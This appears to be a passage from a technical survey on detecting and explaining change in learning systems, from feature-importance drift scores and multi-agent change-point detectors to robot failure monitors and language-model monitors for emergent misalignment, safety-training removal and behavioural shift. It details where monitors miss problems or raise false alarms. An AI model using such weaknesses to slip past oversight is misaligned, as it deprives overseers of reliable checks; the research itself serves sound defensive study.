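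The choice of earlier examples matters too. If the program draws them evenly from the whole stream, many borrowed values come from conditions that no longer exist. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore recommend a reservoir in which each new example replaces a random old one, so recent examples are more common. They tested both methods on electricity price data after swapping the most important feature with another one. The median error after the swap was 0.353 with even sampling and 0.037 with the reservoir. (The error adds up the differences from a conventional calculation over all features.)

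### How smoothing trades lag against noise

Suppose borrowing the pole's angle changes a cart-pole agent's action in 30% of decisions, and after a sudden change in the policy it does so in only 10%. After k further decisions, the expected score is

10% + 20% × (1 − α)^k

The table shows how long the score takes to fall, and its typical random error (one standard deviation) before the change, if decisions are independent.

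| Smoothing rate α | Halfway to the new value | 90% of the way | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 decisions | 2,301 decisions | 1.0 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 69 decisions | 229 decisions | 3.2 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 7 decisions | 22 decisions | 10.5 percentage points |

Making the score respond ten times faster makes it about three times noisier. At the fastest rate, a drop of 20 percentage points is less than two standard deviations, so a reader could hardly distinguish it from chance. If the importance changes steadily instead of jumping, the score lags by about 1/α decisions, or 1,000 decisions at the slowest rate in the table.

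Fumagalli and colleagues found values of α between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments. On an artificial stream of 20,000 loan applications, they changed the rule for granting loans after 15,000 examples. With α = 0.001, the median error was 0.061 before the change and 0.246 after it. With α = 0.01, it was 0.128 before and 0.077 after. When the change came after 10,000 examples instead, the score with α = 0.001 had twice as many examples to adjust, and the median errors after the change were almost equal (0.074 and 0.070).

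An observer can keep two scores, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. Both can use the same measurements, so the second adds almost no work. A lasting gap between them would suggest a recent change, much like a gap between a reactive and a stable learner.

### Sharing credit among features

Permutation importance can mislead when features carry overlapping information. If a model can get most of the information it uses from either of two features, replacing one at a time may barely affect its performance, so both appear unimportant. iSAGE addresses this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It adds the features one by one in random order and credits each with the improvement it brings.

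For example, a surrogate might have a mismatch rate of 40% with no features, 25% with the pole's angle alone, 30% with its turning speed alone, and 5% with both. Adding the angle lowers the mismatch rate by 15 percentage points if it is added first and by 25 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 20. Adding the turning speed lowers it by 10 or 20, for a score of 15. The two scores add up to 35, the total improvement. Permutation scores have no such total, which makes their sizes harder to interpret.

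*iSAGE* proves that the smoothed credits converge to the true values with a variance of order α, but only when the model and the data stay the same. According to the paper, analyzing changing models would need strong assumptions.

The evidence on models that change is therefore experimental. The paper's main test switched at random between six finished models, each with its own data and known importance scores. The alternative method recalculated all scores from a sliding window of the last 1,000 examples, which took 20 times as much computing. The table gives the mean squared errors over 20 runs.

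| Average time between switches | iSAGE | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 examples | 0.038 | 0.420 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.027 | 0.320 |
| 10,000 examples | 0.013 | 0.078 |

The sliding window did badly because it tested the current model on examples whose labels still followed the old rule. In some runs it reached the correct values sooner than iSAGE, but its errors were much larger just after a switch. If the observer can query the policy, relabelling the examples in the window would avoid most of this problem.

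Borrowed values can also produce impossible inputs. In the loan data, applicants with a salary above 75,000 never receive commission, but a borrowed value can assign them a commission. *iSAGE* offers a second version that draws only plausible values, using Hoeffding Adaptive Trees to predict each feature from the others. Commission appeared important under free borrowing because the model used it, but its importance almost vanished with plausible values because salary already contained the same information.

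Free borrowing is probably better for monitoring a policy, since it shows what the policy responds to. Scores based on plausible values can change even if the policy stays the same, because the relations between features can change. Like the mismatch rate, both kinds of score depend on which states the agent visits.

Importance scores can also reveal changes that a model's accuracy does not. In the electricity data, one of the price features is zero for roughly the first 20,000 records and then starts to vary. Both iPFI and iSAGE showed that a forest began to rely on different features, with no visible sign of this in its accuracy. In another test, on a water network with 29 simulated pressure sensors, a faulty sensor stood out clearly in the iSAGE scores. The paper gives no detection delay or false alarm rate for either case.

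### When a new explanation is due

When a score updates with every decision, the reader still has to notice when it has changed. *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that determines when to show a new explanation. When ADWIN detects a change in the model's accuracy, the program collects the next K examples while the model continues learning. It then runs the current model and the last one it explained on stored examples from both times. The program shows how much each feature's importance has risen or fallen only if the discrepancy, the share of examples on which the two models give different answers, exceeds a threshold τ. When it shows a new explanation, the current model becomes the reference for the next comparison.

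The first test used artificial objects with a size, a colour and a shape. The correct answer was "yes" for small red objects during the first 1,250 examples, and for medium or large objects of any colour after that. These rules disagree on 21 of the 27 combinations, or 78%. Muschalik and colleagues ran three kinds of model 100 times each, with K = 300 and τ = 0.3. ADWIN reliably detected the change, and the average discrepancy was also 78%. The importance of size rose from 0.15 to 0.44, and that of colour fell from 0.15 to zero.

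In the second test, which used the loan data, the rule switched from age and salary to age and education. With a forest, salary's importance fell from 0.26 to 0.03 and education's rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Age's importance also rose, from 0.17 to 0.30, although age played a similar part in both rules. The researchers suggest that imperfect learning or the change in the other variables may explain this, and advise caution with importance scores unless the model is accurate.

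In both tests, ADWIN sometimes gave an alarm when nothing had changed, and the discrepancy threshold filtered out these false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many there were. It states that ADWIN's setting of 0.025 keeps the overall false alarm rate below 2.5%, but the proof by Bifet and Gavaldà limits the risk of a false alarm only at each step. The discrepancy threshold is therefore more important than the paper suggests.

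The program explains a change at least K examples late, and it ignores any further alarms while it collects those examples. It also relies on a change in accuracy to raise an alarm, so it could have missed the shift in the electricity model. For a policy, the observer could skip the accuracy alarm, replay stored states at regular intervals, and update the reference version after each explanation.

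Muschalik and colleagues argue that explaining the difference between two models is more efficient than explaining both in full. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) similarly notes that explaining the difference between policies reduces redundancy when the new policy overlaps heavily with one the user already knows. That condition may not hold if an operator releases new versions every few hours, because few readers will remember the exact policy that the latest one is being compared with.

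### What readers can learn from each summary

Importance scores don't show the direction of a change. In the test with artificial objects, the rule changed from accepting only small objects to rejecting only small objects, but the scores showed only that size had become more important.

Feature importance scores would barely change if the delivery robot's braking threshold rose from 5 to 6 metres. The importance of distance is how often the robot's action changes when its distance is replaced with one from another state. This happens when one distance is below the threshold and the other is above it. With distances spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% at a threshold of 5 metres and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% at 6 metres. If the threshold rose from 4 to 6 metres, the importance would be 48% both before and after, although the robot would act differently in 20%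 of states. A surrogate tree would show the new threshold directly.

| | Regions and periods | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer needs | A record of the agent's states | A model they can run on altered inputs |
| When the summary is ready | After the run | During the run, with a lag |
| Where behaviour changed | Shown as regions | Not shown |
| How it changed | Movements that became more or less common | Not shown |
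| Which features matter | Visible only in the choice of boundaries | Shown for every feature |

Partial dependence plots would fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column. They show a model's average output for each value of a feature, so the robot's plot would have a step that moves from 5 to 6 metres. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues show in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects* that the same smoothing formula can keep these plots up to date, with the same trade-off between lag and noise.

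It is still unclear whether people understand any of these summaries of change. The papers on iPFI and iSAGE call for studies with users, and Bewley and colleagues report none. The closest evidence comes from studies of explanations for fixed policies. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, a 2018 paper on comparing the expected outcomes of policies, showed example explanations to 82 people. They preferred explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of single actions, and ample information to little. This is a reason not to make summaries too short, but the study measured people's preferences, not their understanding.

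Other studies have tested how well people understand explanations of a policy. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recruited 116 people to test the hypothesis that people perform better with charts of a policy than with animations of its most probable course. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave 20 people two kinds of policy summary, a new kind and side-by-side graphs of each agent's tasks, and paid bonuses for correct answers to questions about them. People took about as long to answer with either kind. A study of change summaries could use the same design and ask people to predict in which situations the new policy will act differently from the old one.

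## Detectors tested on learning teams and deployed robots

Most of the detection delays given so far come from artificial data streams or games against simple opponents. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) instead introduced changes while two agents were learning to work together, and counted the alarms.

One agent, the speaker, sees the colour of the goal and sends a message. The other, the listener, sees where the landmarks are and moves towards one of them. They share a reward that depends on how close the listener gets to the right landmark. The messages have no meaning at first, so the agents must develop a code. Training lasted 40,000 episodes of 25 steps each. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the reward, making the landmark farthest from the original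 goal the new target. The environment changed once, at a known time, while both policies changed throughout training.

### Alarms from the team's returns

The detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), uses only the team's return from each episode. It first averages the last eight returns, then measures how strongly this average R̄ is moving:

V_e = β (R̄_e − R̄_{e−1})² + (1 − β) V_{e−1}

Here e is the episode, and β is the weight of the newest movement, set to 2/3. A test called KSWIN then compares the ten latest values of V with a sample drawn from the 15 values before them. With these settings, it raises an alarm only if all ten new values lie above, or all below, more than 92% of the older ones.

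Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also applied KSWIN directly to the averaged returns and to the raw returns. The table gives averages over three training runs for each change.

| Signal tested | Planted change | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Repeated alarms after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Reward | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| PPR | Colours | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Averaged returns | Reward | 104 | 298 | 286 |
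| Averaged returns | Colours | 52 | 300 | 296 |
| Raw returns | Reward | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Raw returns | Colours | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

The averaged returns have the shortest detection delays, 104 and 52 episodes, but chance would produce roughly the same delays. They gave 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, so the next alarm after a randomly chosen moment would come about 67 episodes later. The false alarms are frequent because successive averages share seven of their eight returns, which makes it easy for ten in a row to move to the same side. Raw returns vary too much from episode to episode for this to happen often, and in two of the three runs for each change they gave no alarm after the change.

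PPR did better than chance, but it probably didn't detect the change itself. Before the change it gave one alarm every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes, so delays of about 250 episodes are unlikely to be luck. However, its calculations reach back only about 33 episodes, and in all three runs with new colours the alarm came at least 180 episodes after the change. By then, PPR was comparing episodes from after the change only with each other. It may have picked up a burst of unstable returns as the agents revised their code. PPR also gave about 20 alarms per run, with no indication of which one mattered.

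The settings made a large difference. These results are for the change of colours:

| Setting | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Repeated alarms after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: average of 8 returns, β = 0.67 | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Average of 5 returns | 674 | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| Average of 10 returns | 1,100 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 142 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| β = 1 | no alarm in any run | 0 | 0 |

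Lowering β to 0.5 nearly halved the delay but gave five times as many false alarms. By Lorden's limit, that many extra false alarms would shorten an ideal detector's delay by only about a fifth. Averaging over either fewer or more returns lengthened the delay, which suggests that chance strongly affects results with only three runs per setting. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose the final setting using the same three runs that appear in their main results for this change, so the delay of 262 is probably optimistic.

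A person can easily read a chart of returns, but neither the chart nor the alarm shows what the agents now do differently.

### Why learning progress makes a poor baseline

PPR's alarms before the planted change were not entirely false. A return depends on both the policy and its surroundings, and the agents' policies had changed even though nothing outside the team had. Each agent is also part of the other's surroundings, much like an opponent that can switch strategy.

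Suppose a team's average return rises by one point every 1,000 episodes as it learns. A detector that compares the return with a fixed reference and tolerates a difference of two points will raise an alarm after 2,000 episodes, even if nothing outside the team has changed. If an outside change then starts to lower the return at the same rate, the return stays level. Using a reference that moves with recent returns avoids the false alarm, but the detector then catches only sudden changes.

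Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the main difficulties in recognizing when an agent's task has changed. They start their detector only after the agent has spent 50,000 steps on a task, and they use learning algorithms that change the policy gradually. In the speaker and listener experiment, the same wait would have covered the first 2,000 episodes. Waiting helps only if the return has settled by then, and the agent is unmonitored in the meantime.

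Other methods try to separate the two causes. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva report that *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, by Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, uses importance sampling, which reweights data from one policy to estimate results under another. *DARLING* (2026) keeps separate records of the reward and the next state after each action in each state. These outcomes do not depend on how often the policy chooses the action. It also sets aside regular episodes for tests, so the learning algorithm can't stop trying the actions that would reveal a change.

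An observer who controls training could use a simpler test and have a frozen copy of the whole team play an occasional episode. If the frozen team's returns change, the cause must lie outside the policies. This complements the replay of stored states, which shows whether the policy has changed. However, if the frozen team plays only one episode in 20, detecting a change takes about 20 times as long as it would if the team played every episode.

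### Changes in an agent's path

When the policy is fixed, the baseline does not change. In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) look for changes in an agent's environment by comparing the paths it takes. They write each episode as a sequence of visited states and count the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. The Levenshtein distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements. If an agent usually goes A-B-C-D and now goes A-B-E-C-D, the distance is 1. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two neighbouring states as a single edit.

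The first test used a maze of 25 squares, in which a move went sideways instead of in the intended direction 20% of the time. Lee and Shim kept the policy fixed and changed these probabilities by four different amounts, recording 1,000 episodes each time. They used a t-test to compare the average distance from the best path before and after each change. They repeated this with a policy that chose its actions partly at random, making eight changes in total. Three of the ten measures detected all eight, and none gave a false alarm in ten tests without a change.

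Ten tests are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Each test is designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm, so ten tests would produce none about 60% of the time. The Levenshtein distance also didn't rise consistently with the size of the change. With the fixed choice of actions, it averaged 2.65 edits before any change, then 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 after changes of increasing size.

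Lee and Shim did not measure detection delay because their method compares finished batches, but their averages and spreads allow a rough estimate. If the comparisons were independent, the rise from 2.65 to 3.05 would reach three standard errors after about 200 comparisons before the change and 200 after it. The rise from 2.65 to 2.75 would take about 4,600 before and 4,600 after.

In the second test, Lee and Shim raised the gravity or the pole length of the cart-pole in small steps. Two of the ten measures, including Damerau-Levenshtein similarity, detected all 14 changes. But Lee and Shim trained a new network at every step, so the policy changed along with its environment. Two networks trained under the same gravity might also have moved the cart differently. A proper control would compare two such networks, and Lee and Shim do not say whether their tests without a change did this.

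In the maze, a person can compare two paths side by side and see the detour. The cart-pole is harder to interpret because each state becomes one of 10,000 numbered cells.

A change can also be completely invisible in the visited states. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) consider a robot with a weakened joint that its current task doesn't use. As with an opponent whose switch leaves no trace, the robot's movements look the same as before, so it has to test the joint deliberately. When a change does leave traces, the policy still affects how soon they appear, so *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) defines the best policy for detection as the one under which an alarm comes soonest.

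### A robot monitor that learns from each outcome

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) presents SFF, a monitor for robots that run vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. SFF predicts whether the current attempt at a task will fail. It learns from the outcome of every attempt, so it adjusts to changes in the policy or its surroundings, but it does not report them.

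SFF takes internal activations from the VLA each time the VLA plans its next movements, which is every half second in the simulations. A small network, trained before deployment and then frozen, turns these activations into 128 numbers. SFF appends the elapsed time and a constant, then computes a risk score as a weighted sum of the 130 numbers.

Only these weights, θ, change in use. After attempt e, the program chooses the θ that minimizes

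Σ_k ρ^(e−k) × (mean squared error on attempt k) + a ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where the error is the gap between the risk score and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success). The second term, with strength a, holds θ near its original value θ₀ while there are few outcomes to learn from. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) With ρ = 0.999, an old attempt loses half its influence only after about 690 more. Removing this fading altogether made almost no difference, so SFF gains by accumulating outcomes, not by forgetting old ones.

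SFF raises an alarm when the highest score so far in an attempt exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold moves only after successful attempts:

τ ← τ + 0.05 × (F − 0.1)

F is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 if there was none, so a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten sets off an alarm, which is the target rate. When Jadhav and colleagues also moved the threshold after failures on one set of tasks, correct alarms pushed it up too, and the share of failures that SFF flagged fell from 94% to 29%.

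A theorem from earlier research on thresholds of this kind implies that the overall false alarm rate after N successes is within 21/N of the target, which is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 successes and 21 points after 100. This bound applies to the average over the whole run, so the rate can be much higher under particular conditions. The bound doesn't cover missed failures.

### False alarms and early warnings

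In the simulations, the policy stayed fixed while its surroundings changed every 60 attempts, for example through dimmer light, a moved camera or worn gripper fingers. SFF's false alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9% across the sets of tasks. When the light and the objects changed together, it rose to between 19% and 37%, compared with 14% to 28% for a monitor with frozen weights and the same threshold rule. Under these combined changes, the robot failed in up to 78% of attempts, leaving as few as about 13 successes per block of 60 for correcting the threshold.

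The table compares SFF with the frozen monitor on the five test sets. The ranking score is the probability that a failed attempt gets a higher peak score than a successful attempt at the same task, so random guessing would give 0.5. It uses only the part of each attempt before the fastest success's finishing time. The last two columns count alarms at any point in an attempt, for attempts 21 to 60 after a change.

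| Test set | Ranking, frozen | Ranking, SFF | Failures flagged, frozen | Failures flagged, SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 58% | 80% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 58% | 91% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 90% | 93% |
| Spatial, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.752 | 39% | 92% |
| Spatial, fine-tuned policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 67% | 97% |

The last two columns make SFF look better than it is. In the simulations, every failed attempt runs until the time limit, so a clock alone can flag nearly all failures at the end. SFF can learn a weight for elapsed time, which the frozen monitor lacks. Early alarms are more informative. On LIBERO-10, SFF flagged 48% of failures before the fastest success would have ended, against 39% for the frozen monitor, and had fewer false alarms in that period (7.3% against 9.0%). Even these early alarms may come too late to prevent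 the failure.

The exception in the table is a version of the policy that Jadhav and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. On it, SFF neither ranked failures better than the frozen monitor nor flagged more of them early. All the simulations used the same VLA, SmolVLA, so updating didn't help on every version of even one model. Before the first change, while conditions were stable, SFF also ranked failures slightly worse than the frozen monitor on four of the five sets.

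SFF takes 2.18 milliseconds per call on one core of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, which is 0.44% of the time between calls. People can't interpret the monitor because the 128 numbers it weighs have no known meaning. It also needs access to the VLA's activations and a correct label for each attempt.

A monitor with a high ranking score can still raise many false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a monitor that scored 0.972 in hindsight at distinguishing the steps just before a failure from earlier ones, but it averaged 3.32 warnings per episode under normal conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures. On unseen tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared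 with at most 21% for the alternatives.

### When the policy itself is replaced or improves

Jadhav and colleagues also tested SFF on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four VLAs. The recordings switched without warning to another task or another version of the policy. Each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so nearly every switch changed both the policy and its surroundings. After a switch, the frozen monitor's ranking score averaged 0.536, close to chance, and SFF's averaged 0.656. Both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. The researchers report no false alarm rate for the real robots because they had only five runs for setting each threshold.

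They also tried a monitor that started over whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. It ranked failures worse than the frozen monitor did in all the simulations. On one set of tasks the detector was typically 17 attempts late, but the main problem was that resetting discarded useful experience. Even resetting SFF's weights at exactly the right moment made it worse.

A monitor can miss a larger share of failures because the policy gets better. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model judge from an image whether a robot had placed a cube in a tray. Training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge stayed fixed, and training used the simulator's verdicts instead of the judge's. Among failures where the robot was still holding the cube above the tray's floor, the judge wrongly accepted 31.1% before training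 and 50.0% after.

Training had removed most of the failures in which the cube was visibly too high. The tray's rim hid the gap from the camera in a larger share of the failures that remained. Accepted failures of this kind still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. Part of the shift came from the training procedure itself, since refitting the policy to all attempts, good and bad, raised the judge's error rate to 41.4% without improving the policy. Anyone measuring how many failures a monitor misses should therefore repeat the measurement as the policy changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

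### A surrogate that identifies a faulty sensor

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) built a readable monitor by fitting a surrogate model to the policy of a simulated four-legged robot. The surrogate predicts each joint's movement as a regular gait plus a correction, which is the sum of contributions from individual sensors. If the corrections become abnormal, an observer can see which sensor is responsible.

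The policy stayed frozen while the researchers introduced sensor faults. The monitor raised an alarm in 454 of 640 episodes with a fault and in none of the 64 without one. With only 64 fault-free episodes, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5.7%. Of the 454 alarms, 444 came at 5.48 seconds, the earliest time the program allowed an alarm, so the delay mainly reflects that restriction. Replacing or correcting the suspect sensor's readings raised the number of successful walking episodes from 259 to 382.

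Ziegler and colleagues also fitted a surrogate that sums the outputs of many trees to the same data. It predicted the policy's normal actions equally well but identified the faulty sensor in only 5 of 37 cases, compared with 27 for the readable surrogate. High fidelity under normal conditions therefore doesn't show that a surrogate can explain abnormal ones. The comparison somewhat favours the readable surrogate, because the researchers chose ten of the faults after seeing how it performed in early tests. The readable surrogate also depends on the policy staying the same, because after an update, abnormal corrections could come from the new policy as easily as from a broken sensor.

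## Language models followed through training and updates

When the policy is a language model, the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token. Text has no short list of features for a small tree to test, and the mismatch rate is also less useful. If a new version of a model picks the same token as the old one 99% of the time, a 300-token answer stays identical in only about 5% of cases, even if its meaning never changes. An observer has to compare something coarser than exact outputs, such as the concepts active inside the model, its position on a few named traits, or ratings of its answers.

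### A dictionary carried from checkpoint to checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of features. At each token, the activity in one layer is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder calculates a strength for every feature in its dictionary:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

It then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adding the results. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths, so only a few features are active at once. People label a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. One feature might respond to the word "century", and another to anything about user authentication.

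A dictionary fits only one version of the model. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAE-Track, a method that trains a dictionary for each checkpoint. The first dictionary starts from random numbers. Each later one starts from the previous checkpoint's finished dictionary and trains briefly on the new checkpoint's activity.

Their example used a model with 410 million parameters. The first dictionary was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. For the 57 checkpoints in the schedule, that comes to about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every dictionary had been trained from scratch. The last dictionary behaved much like one trained from scratch.

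The shortcut works if the model's activity changes little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step changes the activity by less than ε if the learning rate is low enough. But the later dictionaries are 5,000 steps apart, which raises the limit to 5,000ε, so the support for the shortcut comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

Features for single words mostly existed from the start and often kept their meaning throughout training. Features for broader concepts formed gradually from noise, and some features changed their meaning. One at first responded to "firm" in every sense, as in "a firm threat" and "the US firm", but by the end it responded only to companies.

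A feature's direction inside the model often kept changing after its meaning had settled. An alarm that tracked directions would therefore go off even when the meaning had stayed the same, much as a revised tree can look different and still produce the same actions.

A dictionary can also change when the model has not, because two autoencoders trained on the same activity can learn different features. An observer could check for this by training a dictionary further on an unchanged checkpoint and counting how many labels change. Xu and colleagues call SAE-Track a study tool, not an engineering framework, and they report no alarms, delays or false alarm rates. Their measure of how far a feature has formed uses the passages that activate the feature most at the end of training, so an observer cannot calculate the measure during the run. The models they studied had at most 1.4 billion parameters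 and were learning language from scratch, so the results may not apply to a large model being trained with reinforcement learning.

### Seven named traits

A dictionary can have thousands of features, too many for anyone to read at every checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks only seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. It aims to catch emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

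For each trait, they prompt the original model with instructions that either express or contradict the trait. The difference in average activity between the two sets gives the trait's direction, d_t, which then stays fixed. At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activity, h, and calculate

change in trait t = (h_now − h_start) · d_t

A random forest predicts the share of misaligned answers from the seven changes, and the monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of training data, and tested it on three other sets. A language model classified more than 6% of the actual answers as misaligned at 217 of the 468 test checkpoints.

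| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The traits' main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the change in activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| A dictionary of 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits matters as well as their number.

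The alarm rarely came early. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it came before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Checkpoints were ten training steps apart. All five false alarms came in runs that crossed the line later, so they could also count as early warnings. The monitor mainly removes the need to judge answers at every checkpoint.

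*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment appeared after far fewer steps in supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies example answers, than in reinforcement learning. *Emergent Misalignment*, which scored a model at every checkpoint of its fine-tuning, found that when the training data were medical, made-up facts increased before malicious answers did. An early alarm based on made-up facts would often be false, however, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that they become more common with any fine-tuning, harmless or not.

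### How much the traits explain

One combination of the seven traits (less harmlessness and helpfulness, more power-seeking) accounts for 78.6% of the variation in how the calibration runs drifted. This percentage covers only variation in the seven trait scores, not other changes inside the models. In a separate safety test with 140 prompts, the forests' predictions accounted for 83% of the variation in scores.

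The main axis alone can't distinguish harmful from harmless training. Two runs of the same Llama model had moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In a controlled test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or safe answers. The safe answers produced almost no misalignment, yet in one model they changed the traits 72% as much as the dangerous answers did. The full monitor still distinguished the two well, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

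The trait names make the monitor look more interpretable than it is. The rankings of traits by their importance for detection were almost uncorrelated between models. Nghiem and colleagues advise against interpreting the seven scores as separate measures of the traits, so a lower honesty score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lies more.

The low error rates also depend on how the monitor was calibrated. In the main tests, the researchers trained only small add-ons to each network. When training changed all the weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start. Calibration requires examples of the misbehaviour. Nobody has tested this monitor on reinforcement learning.

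### Differences described in sentences

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model using only their answers. The program groups prompts by topic and collects both versions' answers. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one sentence describing a difference between the versions. The program then has another language model rate how well new answers fit the description, without showing it which version produced them. It keeps descriptions whose ratings separate the two versions, and limits the expected share of false descriptions among them to 5%.

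In one test, the researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In all 144 runs, at least one description identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other topics. A persona is a large change, so the test gives little evidence about whether the descriptions would identify subtle ones.

They also compared a Llama model with a version retrained on another model's reasoning. On one set of prompts, the program kept 108 of 135 descriptions, and about five of those 108 could be false. Some of the others may not matter. Using the weakest description, the correct version's answer was rated higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

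*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a similar method and found undocumented style changes in a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the method missed a hidden assumption about gender that rarely showed in the answers, and the paper's evaluation can't measure how many other differences it missed. These methods suit an observer who has already received an alert and wants to know what changed.

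### A betting test with a tolerance

An outside auditor may need to check whether a model still behaves like the version that passed an earlier evaluation. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that needs only the two versions' answers. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

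The test is anytime-valid and works by betting, like the tests for splits in a tree. For each pair of scores, b from the old version and b′ from the new one, it multiplies the gambler's wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network with outputs between −½ and ½, trained on earlier prompts to distinguish the two versions by their scores. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. Dividing by e^ε reduces the wealth on every prompt, so small differences between the versions don't make it grow on average.

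The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable distance between the versions, measured as the largest average gap between their scores that any such network could detect. Because ε is hard to interpret by itself, Richter and colleagues set it by comparison. Changing a Llama model's sampling settings, which control the randomness and length of its answers, produced a distance of 0.0038 in toxicity, compared with 0.076 for a version trained to refuse less. An auditor who sets ε to 0.0038 accepts as much change as new sampling settings would cause.

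In the first experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three models and saved ten checkpoints of each. With no tolerance, the test detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. In the second, they trained Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks. With low tolerances, the test flagged all five resulting models in every run of 4,000 prompts. The most toxic of the five, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less.

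With unchanged models, the test gave one false alarm in 72 runs. A conventional test, repeated after each batch of prompts, gave four. That difference could easily be chance, so the mathematical guarantee is better support for the low false alarm rate. In the experiment with tolerances, at two of the settings, three of 24 runs (12.5%) gave a false alarm, compared with the guaranteed 5%. This could also be chance, or the true distance may have been larger than estimated, since the estimates kept rising as the researchers added data.

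### What the tolerance lets through

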